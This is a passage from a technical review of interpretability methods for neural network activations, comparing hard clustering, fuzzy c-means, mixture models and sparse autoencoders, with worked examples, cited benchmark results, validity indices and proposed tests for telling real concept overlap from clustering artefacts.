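| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.61 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder on two models and lost on the other two, a weaker result than Shafran and colleagues obtained. Its scores also varied widely between concepts, and for days of the week it scored 1.55 on Qwen but only 0.32 on Llama.

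One reason may be that the benchmark selects one of the mixture's 9,000 regions for each concept. If animals occupy several neighbouring regions, as Shafran and colleagues' results suggest, one region can represent only some of them. The test therefore measures how well a single region captures a concept, and provides little evidence about descriptions that share an item among regions.

The benchmark supports the use of prototypes. For every language model, methods did better when they sampled around a concept's average activation vector than when they sampled around zero. On Gemma-3-1B, sampling randomly in all directions around that average scored 1.39, close to the mixture's 1.40. On the other three models, this method scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so the directions mattered there too.

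To select a region, Appapogu and colleagues took its average responsibility over examples of the concept and subtracted its average over unrelated examples. They also divided the logarithm of each region's weighted density by a temperature, τ, before calculating the responsibilities. When τ is small, one region receives nearly all the responsibility for an example, and as τ grows, the responsibilities become nearly equal.

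The fuzziness parameter has the same role in fuzzy c-means, whose memberships can be written as

uₖ ∝ exp(−ln dₖ² / (m − 1))

In this form, m − 1 is a temperature applied to the logarithm of the squared distance. In the 768-dimensional example, a typical item's responsibility in its own group falls from above 0.999 at τ = 1 to 0.62 at τ = 100. Adding a temperature to a mixture model lets the analyst control apparent overlap in the same way as changing m in fuzzy c-means. The responsibilities are ordinary probabilities under the fitted model only at τ = 1.

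### Activation ranges in single neurons

A graded description can also apply to a single neuron's activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* takes labelled texts, such as news articles sorted into business, sport, world affairs and technology, and plots each neuron's activations separately for each label. These distributions are close to bell curves. In Llama-3.2-3B, between 91% and almost 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, had cumulative curves within ten percentage points of a normal distribution's.

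The method then gives each concept c a range of activations in each neuron:

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations for that concept. A normal distribution has about 98.8% of its values in this range. To remove a concept from the model's behaviour, the method sets an activation to zero only if it falls inside the concept's range, while ordinary neuron masking sets the whole neuron to zero.

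A range is more useful when the concepts' mean activations are further apart. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the range for one concept contains about 7% of the other's activations, compared with 69% if they are two standard deviations apart.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that overlap is limited in the neurons that respond most strongly to a concept, greater in middle-ranked neurons, and greatest in the weakest. In GPT-2, the curves overlap substantially in early layers and begin to separate around the fifth or sixth layer. These descriptions come mainly from plots, but the interventions roughly indicate how much overlap remains.

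In GPT-2, setting to zero only the activations in a news topic's range cut accuracy on that topic by 85 percentage points and on the other topics by 6. Masking whole neurons cut accuracy by 87 points on the target topic and 16 on the others. In Llama, both methods cut accuracy on the target topic by about 93 points, but accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points with range masking and 66 with whole-neuron masking. Range masking was therefore more selective in both models, but in Llama either many activations for other topics must have fallen inside the masked range, or those topics must have depended heavily on the few that did.

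Range masking also did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Llama's perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 after range masking for news topics and to 12.8 after neuron masking. Both methods assign activations in an all-or-nothing way, so this compares a fine hard description with a coarse one.

A single activation also cannot distinguish concepts that activate a neuron equally. The invented neuron that responds to cats and cars has the same activation for either, so both concepts have the same range. The cat on the car doubles the activation, which could then fall outside that range even though both concepts are present.

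Some real texts at the edges of an activation range seem to mix themes. One Llama neuron responds mainly to technology news. Articles near the centre of its technology range concern microprocessors, while those near the upper edge include one on subscription plans for wireless internet, which is also a business story. But these are a few selected examples, and an unusually high activation could have other causes.

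### How separable the concepts are

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured the overlap between such distributions directly. For k concepts with activation distributions f₁ to fₖ in one unit, they calculate

D = √{[H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k}

where M is the average of the distributions and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

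For a sense of scale, a neuron that is only ever high or low would score 0.73 if it were high for 90% of the texts about one concept and 10% of those about another. At 65% and 35%, it would score 0.26.

The table gives the average scores for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and for two sparse autoencoders trained on it, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

| Dataset | Original neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
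|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotions | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Article categories (DBpedia) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Sentence sentiment (SST-2) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The score of 0.26 for film reviews corresponds to the weaker of the two imaginary neurons, so a typical original neuron separates positive from negative reviews poorly. The overlap is much greater than the plots in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* suggest, probably in part because the average includes every neuron in the layer, not only those that respond strongly. The models also differ.

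Sparse autoencoders reduced the overlap on every dataset but did not remove it. Some of their advantage may come from the scoring rule, which gives a unit a score of 1 whenever all its activations come from one concept. A latent active on only a few texts could score 1 by chance. The published version, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), adds a second model, DeepSeek-R1, and again finds greater separability in the autoencoders.

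### Suppression by posterior probability

Fereidouni and colleagues also use these distributions for a graded intervention. For an activation x, they calculate the probability that it came from the target concept, assuming that all concepts are equally common beforehand:

pᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

If the activation falls within 2.5 standard deviations of the target concept's mean, they then multiply it by 1 − pᵢ(x). Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8, and the density at that value is 0.3 for the target concept and 0.1 for the only other concept. The posterior probability pᵢ(x) is 0.75, so the method reduces the activation to 2.

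These posterior probabilities are responsibilities for a single unit, with the labels known in advance. They sum to one, which suits these datasets because each text has exactly one label.

Fereidouni and colleagues measure selectivity as the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on other concepts. They compare their method with range masking and with adaptive dampening, a graded version of range masking that *Neurons Speak in Ranges* introduced. Adaptive dampening suppresses activations strongly near the concept's mean and less towards the edges of the range. The table shows each method's selectivity, followed by the increase in perplexity, on Gemma's original neurons.

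| Dataset | Range masking | Adaptive dampening | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.07 and 0.51 | 0.11 and 0.29 | 0.38 and 0.57 |
| News topics | 0.06 and 1.06 | 0.05 and 0.56 | 0.34 and 0.38 |
| Emotions | 0.03 and 0.80 | 0.03 and 0.44 | 0.05 and 0.15 |
| Article categories | 0.17 and 0.70 | 0.12 and 0.39 | 0.11 and 0.08 |
| Sentence sentiment | 0.08 and 0.40 | 0.03 and 0.23 | 0.27 and 0.31 |

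Suppression by posterior probability was the most selective of the three methods on every dataset except article categories. But it differs from range masking in more than its grading. It uses the distributions of all the concepts, while range masking and adaptive dampening use only the target concept's distribution. It also acts on every neuron in the layer, while the other two act on a selected fraction.

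Comparing range masking with adaptive dampening is a better test of grading, because both use the same rule for selecting neurons and differ mainly in whether suppression is complete or partial. Fereidouni and colleagues compared them on five datasets, using the original neurons and four sparse autoencoders, for 25 comparisons in total. Adaptive dampening raised perplexity less in all 25. It was more selective in 21 when selectivity was measured by the model's confidence in its answers, but in only 14 when it was measured by accuracy, including just one of the five comparisons on the original neurons.

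The lower perplexity is partly expected because adaptive dampening removes less of each activation. A hard method with a narrower range might also do less damage. The results therefore support using graded suppression to limit side effects and shift confidence selectively, but they give little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy.

AURA, an earlier graded method, reduces every activation of a neuron by the same factor, based on how well the neuron separates the target concept from the others. Suppression by posterior probability varies with each activation. It was the most selective of all the methods tested in 13 of the 25 accuracy comparisons, and AURA in 10. Varying the suppression thus had a modest advantage over using one factor per neuron, and it usually raised perplexity less.

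### Factorisation and the link to k-means

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, the additive code that did well against DUNE's subunits when vision-language models judged coherence, finds directions zⱼ and coefficients yᵢⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ |xᵢ − Σⱼ yᵢⱼzⱼ|², with every yᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The directions can contain negative numbers. If each item can have only one non-zero coefficient, and that coefficient must equal 1, the objective is the same as that of k-means.

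Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied this method to language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They factorised MLP activations from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into directions, each a combination of neurons that tend to be active together. In steering tests, these directions did better than sparse autoencoder latents and a supervised baseline. The result favours one additive code over another, but the tests did not compare either code with a hard version of itself.

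Sparse autoencoders have a similar relationship to k-means. The squared distance from an item x to a prototype pⱼ is |x|² − 2pⱼ·x + |pⱼ|². Since |x|² is the same for every prototype, the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of

pⱼ·x − |pⱼ|²/2

This is a weighted sum of the item's coordinates plus a constant, which is what the first layer of an autoencoder computes for each latent. K-means is therefore an autoencoder that sets the latent with the largest value to 1 and all others to 0, then outputs that latent's prototype.

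A sparse autoencoder can keep the latent's value instead of replacing it with 1. With one active latent, its output can vary along a line, while k-means returns a single point for each cluster. If a cat at strength 3 is represented by the point (3, 0), k-means with a prototype at (1, 0) returns (1, 0), while an autoencoder with a latent in the cat direction can return (3, 0). With two active latents, the output can cover part of a plane.

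Each combination of active latents in a sparse autoencoder defines its own region of activation space, and within a region the output changes linearly with the input. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) prove in *SplInterp* that sparse autoencoders generalise k-means in this sense. They also show that the most accurate description of this type would resemble k-means with a separate set of local directions in each region. A sparse autoencoder is less accurate because its regions share directions, but sharing them also lets it describe many combinations of concepts without a separate cluster for each.

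The mixture of factor analysers is close to that more accurate description, but it showed no consistent advantage. With 32,000 regions, it had lower squared error than sparse autoencoders in one of the two Gemma layers and one of the two Llama layers, although Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders reconstructed activations better in every setting. A mixture of that size contains about 350,000 prototypes and local directions, several times the number of latents in the autoencoders.

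### The number of active latents

A sparse autoencoder also needs a setting that controls how many latents are active on each input. Some fix the number directly, and others control it through a penalty during training. If the number is wrong, the autoencoder can learn the wrong directions.

Suppose three photographs are equally common, one of a cat at (1, 0), one of a car at (0, 1) and one of a cat on a car at (1, 1). An autoencoder has two latents but can use only one at a time. With the correct directions, it reconstructs the first two photographs exactly and omits one concept from the third, for a total squared error of 1. If the cat latent tilts about 32 degrees towards the car direction, the total error falls to 0.38. The autoencoder then reconstructs the cat on the car better, but it adds some car to the photograph of the cat alone, reconstructing it as (0.72, 0.45).

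Allowing two active latents makes the correct solution possible but does not guarantee it. The directions (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) also reconstruct all three photographs exactly with non-negative coefficients. With these directions, the coefficients for a cat alone are 4/3 and 2/3, so both latents are active although only one concept is present. If the autoencoder can always use two latents, the reconstruction error is no lower for the correct directions.

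Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when too few latents could be active, autoencoders mixed correlated concepts to improve reconstruction. When too many could be active, the autoencoders learned other solutions that also mixed concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active latents.

Results on labelled concepts also suggest that greater sparsity is not always better. Fereidouni and colleagues found that separability usually rose as fewer latents were active. However, it fell by 18% on sentence sentiment when the average number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55, and by 12% on film reviews when that number dropped from 48 to 15.

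Choosing the number of active latents is thus a problem similar to choosing the fuzziness parameter m. Both settings affect how many concepts an input appears to contain, and there is no simple way to determine the correct value from the data. The additive code's advantage on the cat and car photographs depends on using the right number of active latents. With the wrong number, an autoencoder can show two concepts where there is one, as fuzzy c-means can.

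### Latents that belong together

Some latents are also hard to interpret individually. A concept with several dimensions cannot lie along one direction. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which an autoencoder has to cover with several latents. Neighbouring days may activate some of the same latents. Shafran and colleagues point out that nothing in the autoencoder shows that these latents form one concept.

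This may contribute to their finding that, on average, 75% of the latents active on an input had no direct interpretation in its context. The descriptions came from the inputs that activated each latent most strongly, so they could easily miss what a latent contributes when it is less active or in combination with others.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) examined such groups in GPT-2 small in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*. They found clusters of latents that tended to be active together. The relative strengths of these latents varied in meaningful ways that were easier to see in the group than in a single latent. In some clusters the latents combined to express a more specific meaning, and in others their balance reflected an ambiguity in the text. Most of the latents could still be interpreted separately. The clusters were smaller and rarer in autoencoders with more latents, so at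 least some of the grouping probably comes from having too few latents to represent finer distinctions.

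## How to tell real overlap from a failed clustering

An even split between two fuzzy clusters has more possible causes than an even split between two latents. For example, an input might have memberships of 0.5 in a cat cluster and 0.5 in a car cluster. The table lists six explanations and a test for each.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts are present | Remove the cat from the photograph | The car membership rises and the unit stays active |
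| The input is a blend of exclusive concepts | Fit an additive code to many inputs | More of one concept always means less of the other |
| Neither concept is present | Measure the coefficients of both concepts | Both are close to zero |
| The number of clusters is wrong | Refit with more clusters and with fewer | The input gets a cluster of its own, or the two clusters merge around it |
| High dimension has flattened the memberships | Project new inputs onto the line between two k-means prototypes | They form two groups with a gap between them |
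| The input is an outlier | Compare its distance to the nearest prototype with other inputs' distances | Its distance is much larger |

Flattening and a wrong number of clusters affect the whole clustering, so it makes sense to check for them before examining individual inputs. No single test is conclusive. For example, an unusually strong concept can also put an input far from every prototype.

### Indices based on memberships alone

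Analysts often judge a fuzzy clustering by a validity index, a single number for its quality. Bezdek's partition coefficient is the average, over the n items, of the sum of each item's squared memberships:

PC = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ²

It equals 1 if every item belongs wholly to one cluster and 1/c if every item is spread equally over all c clusters. Partition entropy measures the same spread in another way:

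PE = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ ln uᵢⱼ

It runs from 0 for hard assignment to ln c for equal memberships. A high coefficient and a low entropy both count as good.

Both indices improve automatically as m approaches 1. Each membership then approaches 0 or 1, so the sum of each item's squared memberships approaches 1 and the entropy of its memberships approaches 0. The table shows this for an item at squared distances of 1 and 4 from two fixed prototypes.

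| m | Partition coefficient | Partition entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

K-means gets a perfect score on any data, including random noise, so neither index can help choose between hard and graded descriptions.

Halkidi, Batistakis and Vazirgiannis, in *Clustering Validity Checking Methods*, list this sensitivity to m among the drawbacks of the two indices. Another is that both tend to rise or fall with the number of clusters. When m is very large, for example, the partition coefficient is close to 1/c, so it favours two clusters whatever the data. The indices also ignore the positions of the items. Halkidi and colleagues write that a coefficient near 1/c means either that the data have no clusters or that the algorithm failed to find them, so the coefficient cannot tell these two cases apart.

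### The Xie–Beni index

Xie and Beni (1991), in *A validity measure for fuzzy clustering*, proposed an index that also uses distances:

XB = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ² dᵢⱼ² / (n × D²)

where D is the distance between the two closest prototypes. The index is low when items are close to their prototypes and the prototypes are far apart. For the five items at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, with prototypes at 1 and 9 and m = 2, the sum is about 10 and the index is 10 / (5 × 64), or 0.03.

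If two prototypes coincide, D is zero and the index is infinite. *Categorization Axioms for Clustering Results* (2014) regards this as the correct result for an improper clustering. An infinite index therefore indicates prototype collapse, which only lowers the partition coefficient.

However, the Xie–Beni index is biased towards graded memberships. For fixed prototypes, fuzzy c-means at m = 2 computes the memberships that minimise the sum in the index. Hard assignment of the same five items to the same prototypes gives a sum of 18 and an index of 0.06. The index would be lower, and so better, at m = 2 than under hard assignment whether the item at 5 was a mixture of the two groups or a stray point.

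High dimension also raises this index. In the earlier example of two groups with centres 10 apart, the index for a typical item is 0.02 in two dimensions and 4.1 in 768, although the groups are equally easy to separate in both. The index rises because noise in the extra dimensions adds to the distances from items to prototypes but not to the distance between prototypes.

Kim and Lee (2024) argue in *A New Validity Measure for Fuzzy C-Means Clustering* that the distance between two prototypes does not show how much their clusters overlap. They instead measure overlap from the memberships, so the result still depends on m.

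You can't tell from any of these indices what the clusters mean. For the four equally common kinds of photograph (a cat, a car, both and neither), the three solutions described earlier have clusters with different meanings, but all three have a partition coefficient of 0.71 and a Xie–Beni index of 0.25.

### Comparison with data that have no clusters

An index is easier to interpret when compared with its value on a null, which is comparable data without any groups. *A simple and fast method to determine the parameters for fuzzy c-means* uses shuffled data as the null, both to choose m and to test for real structure. Schwämmle and Jensen require every cluster to have at least one item with a membership above 0.5. As m rises, the shuffled data stop meeting this condition before the real data do. Between those two values of m, only the real data yield a full set of clusters. If the two values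 coincide, Schwämmle and Jensen recommend discarding the dataset as too noisy.

For activation vectors, shuffling the values within each vector spreads the variance almost evenly over the dimensions, which lowers the value of m at which prototypes collapse. A single elongated cloud of points would therefore pass the test despite having no separate groups, because its prototypes would collapse at a higher m than those of its shuffled copy. A stricter null model would use random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so that the cloud's overall shape could not explain any remaining difference.

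### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, apply nulls to single units. Their index is high when a unit's strongest inputs fall into separate clusters with recognisable meanings. They compute it in six steps:

1. Collect the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, and convert each into a vector with CLIP.
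2. Run k-means with two to five clusters and keep the result with the highest average silhouette. A patch's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. This average measures geometric quality.
3. Measure how well the clusters match the images' class labels, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they correspond exactly.
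4. Compare each cluster's average vector with CLIP's vectors for 1,602 text prompts. Subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest, and average this gap over the clusters. A large gap suggests that a cluster has one clear name.
5. Compare each of the three scores with 20 values from randomised data, and convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the chance level.
6. Multiply the three calibrated scores.

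A unit at chance on all three scores has an index of 0.125. A unit that scores 0.95 on two of them and 0.5 on the third has an index of 0.45, so a high index requires all three kinds of evidence.

Gupta and Kumar tested the index on the last two stages of ResNet-50 with images from Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen real unit scores higher than a randomised one, where 0.5 means no difference.

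| Score | Earlier stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| Geometric quality | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Match to labels | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Distinctness of meaning | 0.820 | 0.874 |

The table and the paper's introduction agree on the full index in the final stage, but one passage gives 0.599 instead. Scores were generally higher in the final stage, where the median was above the scores of three quarters of the units in the earlier stage. In one high-scoring unit, 54% of the patches showed column-like structures and 46% showed foliage.

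Gupta and Kumar say they create the null for geometric quality by rotating all of a unit's vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, and the silhouette depends only on distances, so the rotated data should give the same score as the original, apart from random variation in k-means. The perfect separation in the table therefore cannot come from this null as described, which also casts doubt on the result for the full index. Rotating each vector independently would destroy the clusters and give a meaningful null.

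The score for distinctness of meaning measures whether each cluster has a clear best description, but it does not compare the clusters with each other. Two clusters of dog photographs could both match "dog" clearly and score well, even though their meanings are not distinct.

Gupta and Kumar then replaced image patches for ten high-scoring units in the final stage. Inserting a patch from the same cluster raised the unit's activation by an average of 0.15, relative to its typical range. A patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it, as did a patch that strongly activated an unrelated unit. Inserting a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect.

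These interventions are evidence that a patch's content affects the unit. Patches from the other cluster lowered the activation, which is surprising because a polysemantic unit should respond to both of its clusters. Those patches may have fitted poorly into the surrounding image. The experiment measured only the unit's activation, so it did not test whether the unit affects the network's output.

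The rankings of units were not very stable. The ranking from 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with the original ranking from 50, and changing the text encoder gave meaning scores that correlated at 0.21 with the originals. The index also gives higher scores to well-separated clusters, because inputs that lie between two clusters lower the silhouette. A low score could therefore mean either that a unit has one meaning or that its meanings overlap.

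### A test with planted concepts

The most direct way to compare hard and graded descriptions is to build activation vectors from known concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for several kinds of autoencoder, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active concepts per vector. A similar test could include fuzzy c-means:

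1. Choose the directions dᵢ and coefficients fᵢ, and calculate x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ plus noise. In separate datasets, let the inputs contain one concept at a time, independent combinations of concepts (including none), and blends whose coefficients sum to one. Add a dataset of ordinary clusters, so that the data do not always favour an additive code.
2. Vary the number of dimensions, the amount of noise and the strength of the concepts.
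3. Fit k-means, fuzzy c-means at several values of m, and an additive code. Give each method the same training data and the same number of prototypes or directions.
4. Calculate graded memberships from the k-means prototypes, and hard assignments from the fuzzy c-means prototypes. This isolates the effect of grading from the effect of finding different prototypes.
5. On new vectors, score how well each method recovers the directions, which concepts are present, and the size of each coefficient.

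The first score could be the mean correlation coefficient used in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations. It pairs each learned direction with a different true direction to get the best overall match and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports this coefficient separately from an F1 score (the F-measure described earlier), which measures how well each latent's activity matches the presence of its concept. To apply the F1 score to memberships, an analyst would need to choose a threshold using the training data.

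The four photographs show why the scores must be separate. The solution that divides them into "cat" and "no cat" has prototypes at about (0.95, 0.5) and (0.05, 0.5). The first has a cosine of 0.89 with the cat direction, and the second has a cosine of almost 1 with the car direction. The average is 0.94, although the solution does not separate photographs with cars from those without.

Reconstruction error cannot replace these scores either. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder. When all concepts were equally common, three of them explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concept directions. For one of the three, only three of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth type, TopK, allows a fixed number of active latents on each input, and it recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some concepts were much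 rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common concepts. The proposed test should include more than one additive method, because a poor result for one autoencoder would not rule out additive codes in general.

For real activations, where the true concepts are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions whose latent directions they kept at or near random starting points. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for trained autoencoders, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72. The best baseline allowed some learning, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This allows a component of up to 0.6 along a learned direction. With completely fixed directions, the causal editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the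 trained version. Fuzzy c-means needs a similar baseline, such as memberships computed from randomly placed prototypes.

### Recovered directions that have no effect

A latent's direction may closely match a concept's even if the latent does not respond to that concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network that represented 22 concepts in eight dimensions. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders, one that allowed four active latents and a deliberately poor one that allowed 13. A concept counted as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with a latent's direction.

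The better autoencoder recovered all 22 concepts, but the matching latents for two of them were never active when the concept was present. Setting those latents to zero therefore had no effect, although their cosine similarities were above 0.999. The poorer autoencoder recovered 18 concepts, and three of the matching latents were never active.

The paper's abstract puts the share of recovered features with no causal effect much higher, at up to 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched latents were never active. It includes all matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold. The later figures of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 are better estimates of how often a recovered direction had no effect, though they come from one small network.

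Superposition explains the two failures in the better autoencoder. The toy network placed some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the autoencoder used one latent for both concepts in a pair. Since the latent could not have a negative activation, it responded to only one of them. But forcing it to a negative value strongly increased the network's output for the other. Detection and steering need separate tests because a latent can produce a concept that it fails to detect.

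A prototype can lie exactly on the cat direction while membership in its cluster falls as the cat feature gets stronger. The prototype's position and the way memberships change with feature strength therefore need separate tests.

Bal also found that incomplete training can look like superposition. The networks had 20 dimensions for 20 concepts, so each concept could have had its own. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of concepts appeared to share dimensions when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and 82% did when each was absent from 99%. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare concepts appear in few training examples, so the network takes longer to separate them. Overlap that disappears with further training does not show that the network lacks room for its concepts.

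### Stability across starts and settings

If a clustering reflects real groups, different random starts should usually find the same ones. *Identifying Windows of Susceptibility by Temporal Gene Analysis* ran fuzzy c-means on gene activity from 30 additional starts and compared the results with its original six clusters. The average adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.996. Each gene had been assigned to its most likely cluster, so this shows that the hard assignments were stable but is weaker evidence that the graded memberships were. A direct check would match the clusters between runs and compare each gene's memberships.

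Stable results across different starts are not enough to show real overlap, because prototypes that always collapse to the mean are also stable. Instability can be more informative. For the four photographs, different starts lead to clusters with different meanings, which would show that the data do not favour any one interpretation.

The value of m needs the same check. With two clusters and fixed prototypes, changing m doesn't change how inputs rank by how evenly they are split, so a stable ranking is not evidence of overlap. A more useful check is to refit the prototypes at each m and see whether their positions and descriptions stay the same. An analyst should also report how the share of ambiguous inputs changes with m.

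Analysts should also vary the number of clusters. *Analysing time course microarray data using Bioconductor* recommends always checking how conclusions depend on this number, and suggests using fewer clusters if some are sparse. For a polysemantic unit, however, a sparse cluster might be a rare meaning, so analysts should examine its inputs before removing it.

### Reconstruction of new data

Another test is to fit the prototypes on one set of inputs and use them to reconstruct others. Hard assignment replaces each new input with its nearest prototype, while graded assignment can replace it with the average of all the prototypes, weighted by membership. If the memberships capture real blends, graded assignment should have a lower reconstruction error than hard assignment on new inputs that lie between clusters.

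This test can support a blend, but it cannot show that two concepts are both present. With prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the graded reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) for both the cat on the car and the empty photograph. In both cases, the squared error falls from 1 with the nearest prototype alone to 0.5 with the graded reconstruction, although the empty photograph contains neither concept. An additive code with the correct directions reconstructs both photographs exactly. For a cat alone at strength 3, grading raises the squared error from 4 to 5.3.

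### Changing one concept at a time

Interventions can separate explanations that fit the same memberships. For the unit that responds to cats and cars, one could edit a photograph to contain a cat, a car, both or neither, keeping the background the same. If the two concepts contribute independently, adding the cat should raise the unit's activation by about the same amount with or without the car. If the unit responds to the combination, the cat should have a larger effect when the car is present. Bal's audit tested each concept only in isolation, so it provides no evidence about such interactions.

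A second experiment would subtract the cat direction from the network's activation vector for the cat on the car. This should affect the network's output about cats much more than its output about cars. Repeating the test with the car direction, and with random directions of the same length, would show whether the effect is specific to the direction subtracted.

An analyst cannot run this experiment by changing one membership at a time, because the memberships sum to one. Moving the vector for the cat on the car from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), parallel to the line between the prototypes, lowers its cat membership from 0.5 to 0.17, but it removes only half of the cat component and increases the car component by 50%. Subtracting (1, 0) removes the cat component and leaves the car component unchanged, but this requires the concept's direction and coefficient, which the memberships do not provide.
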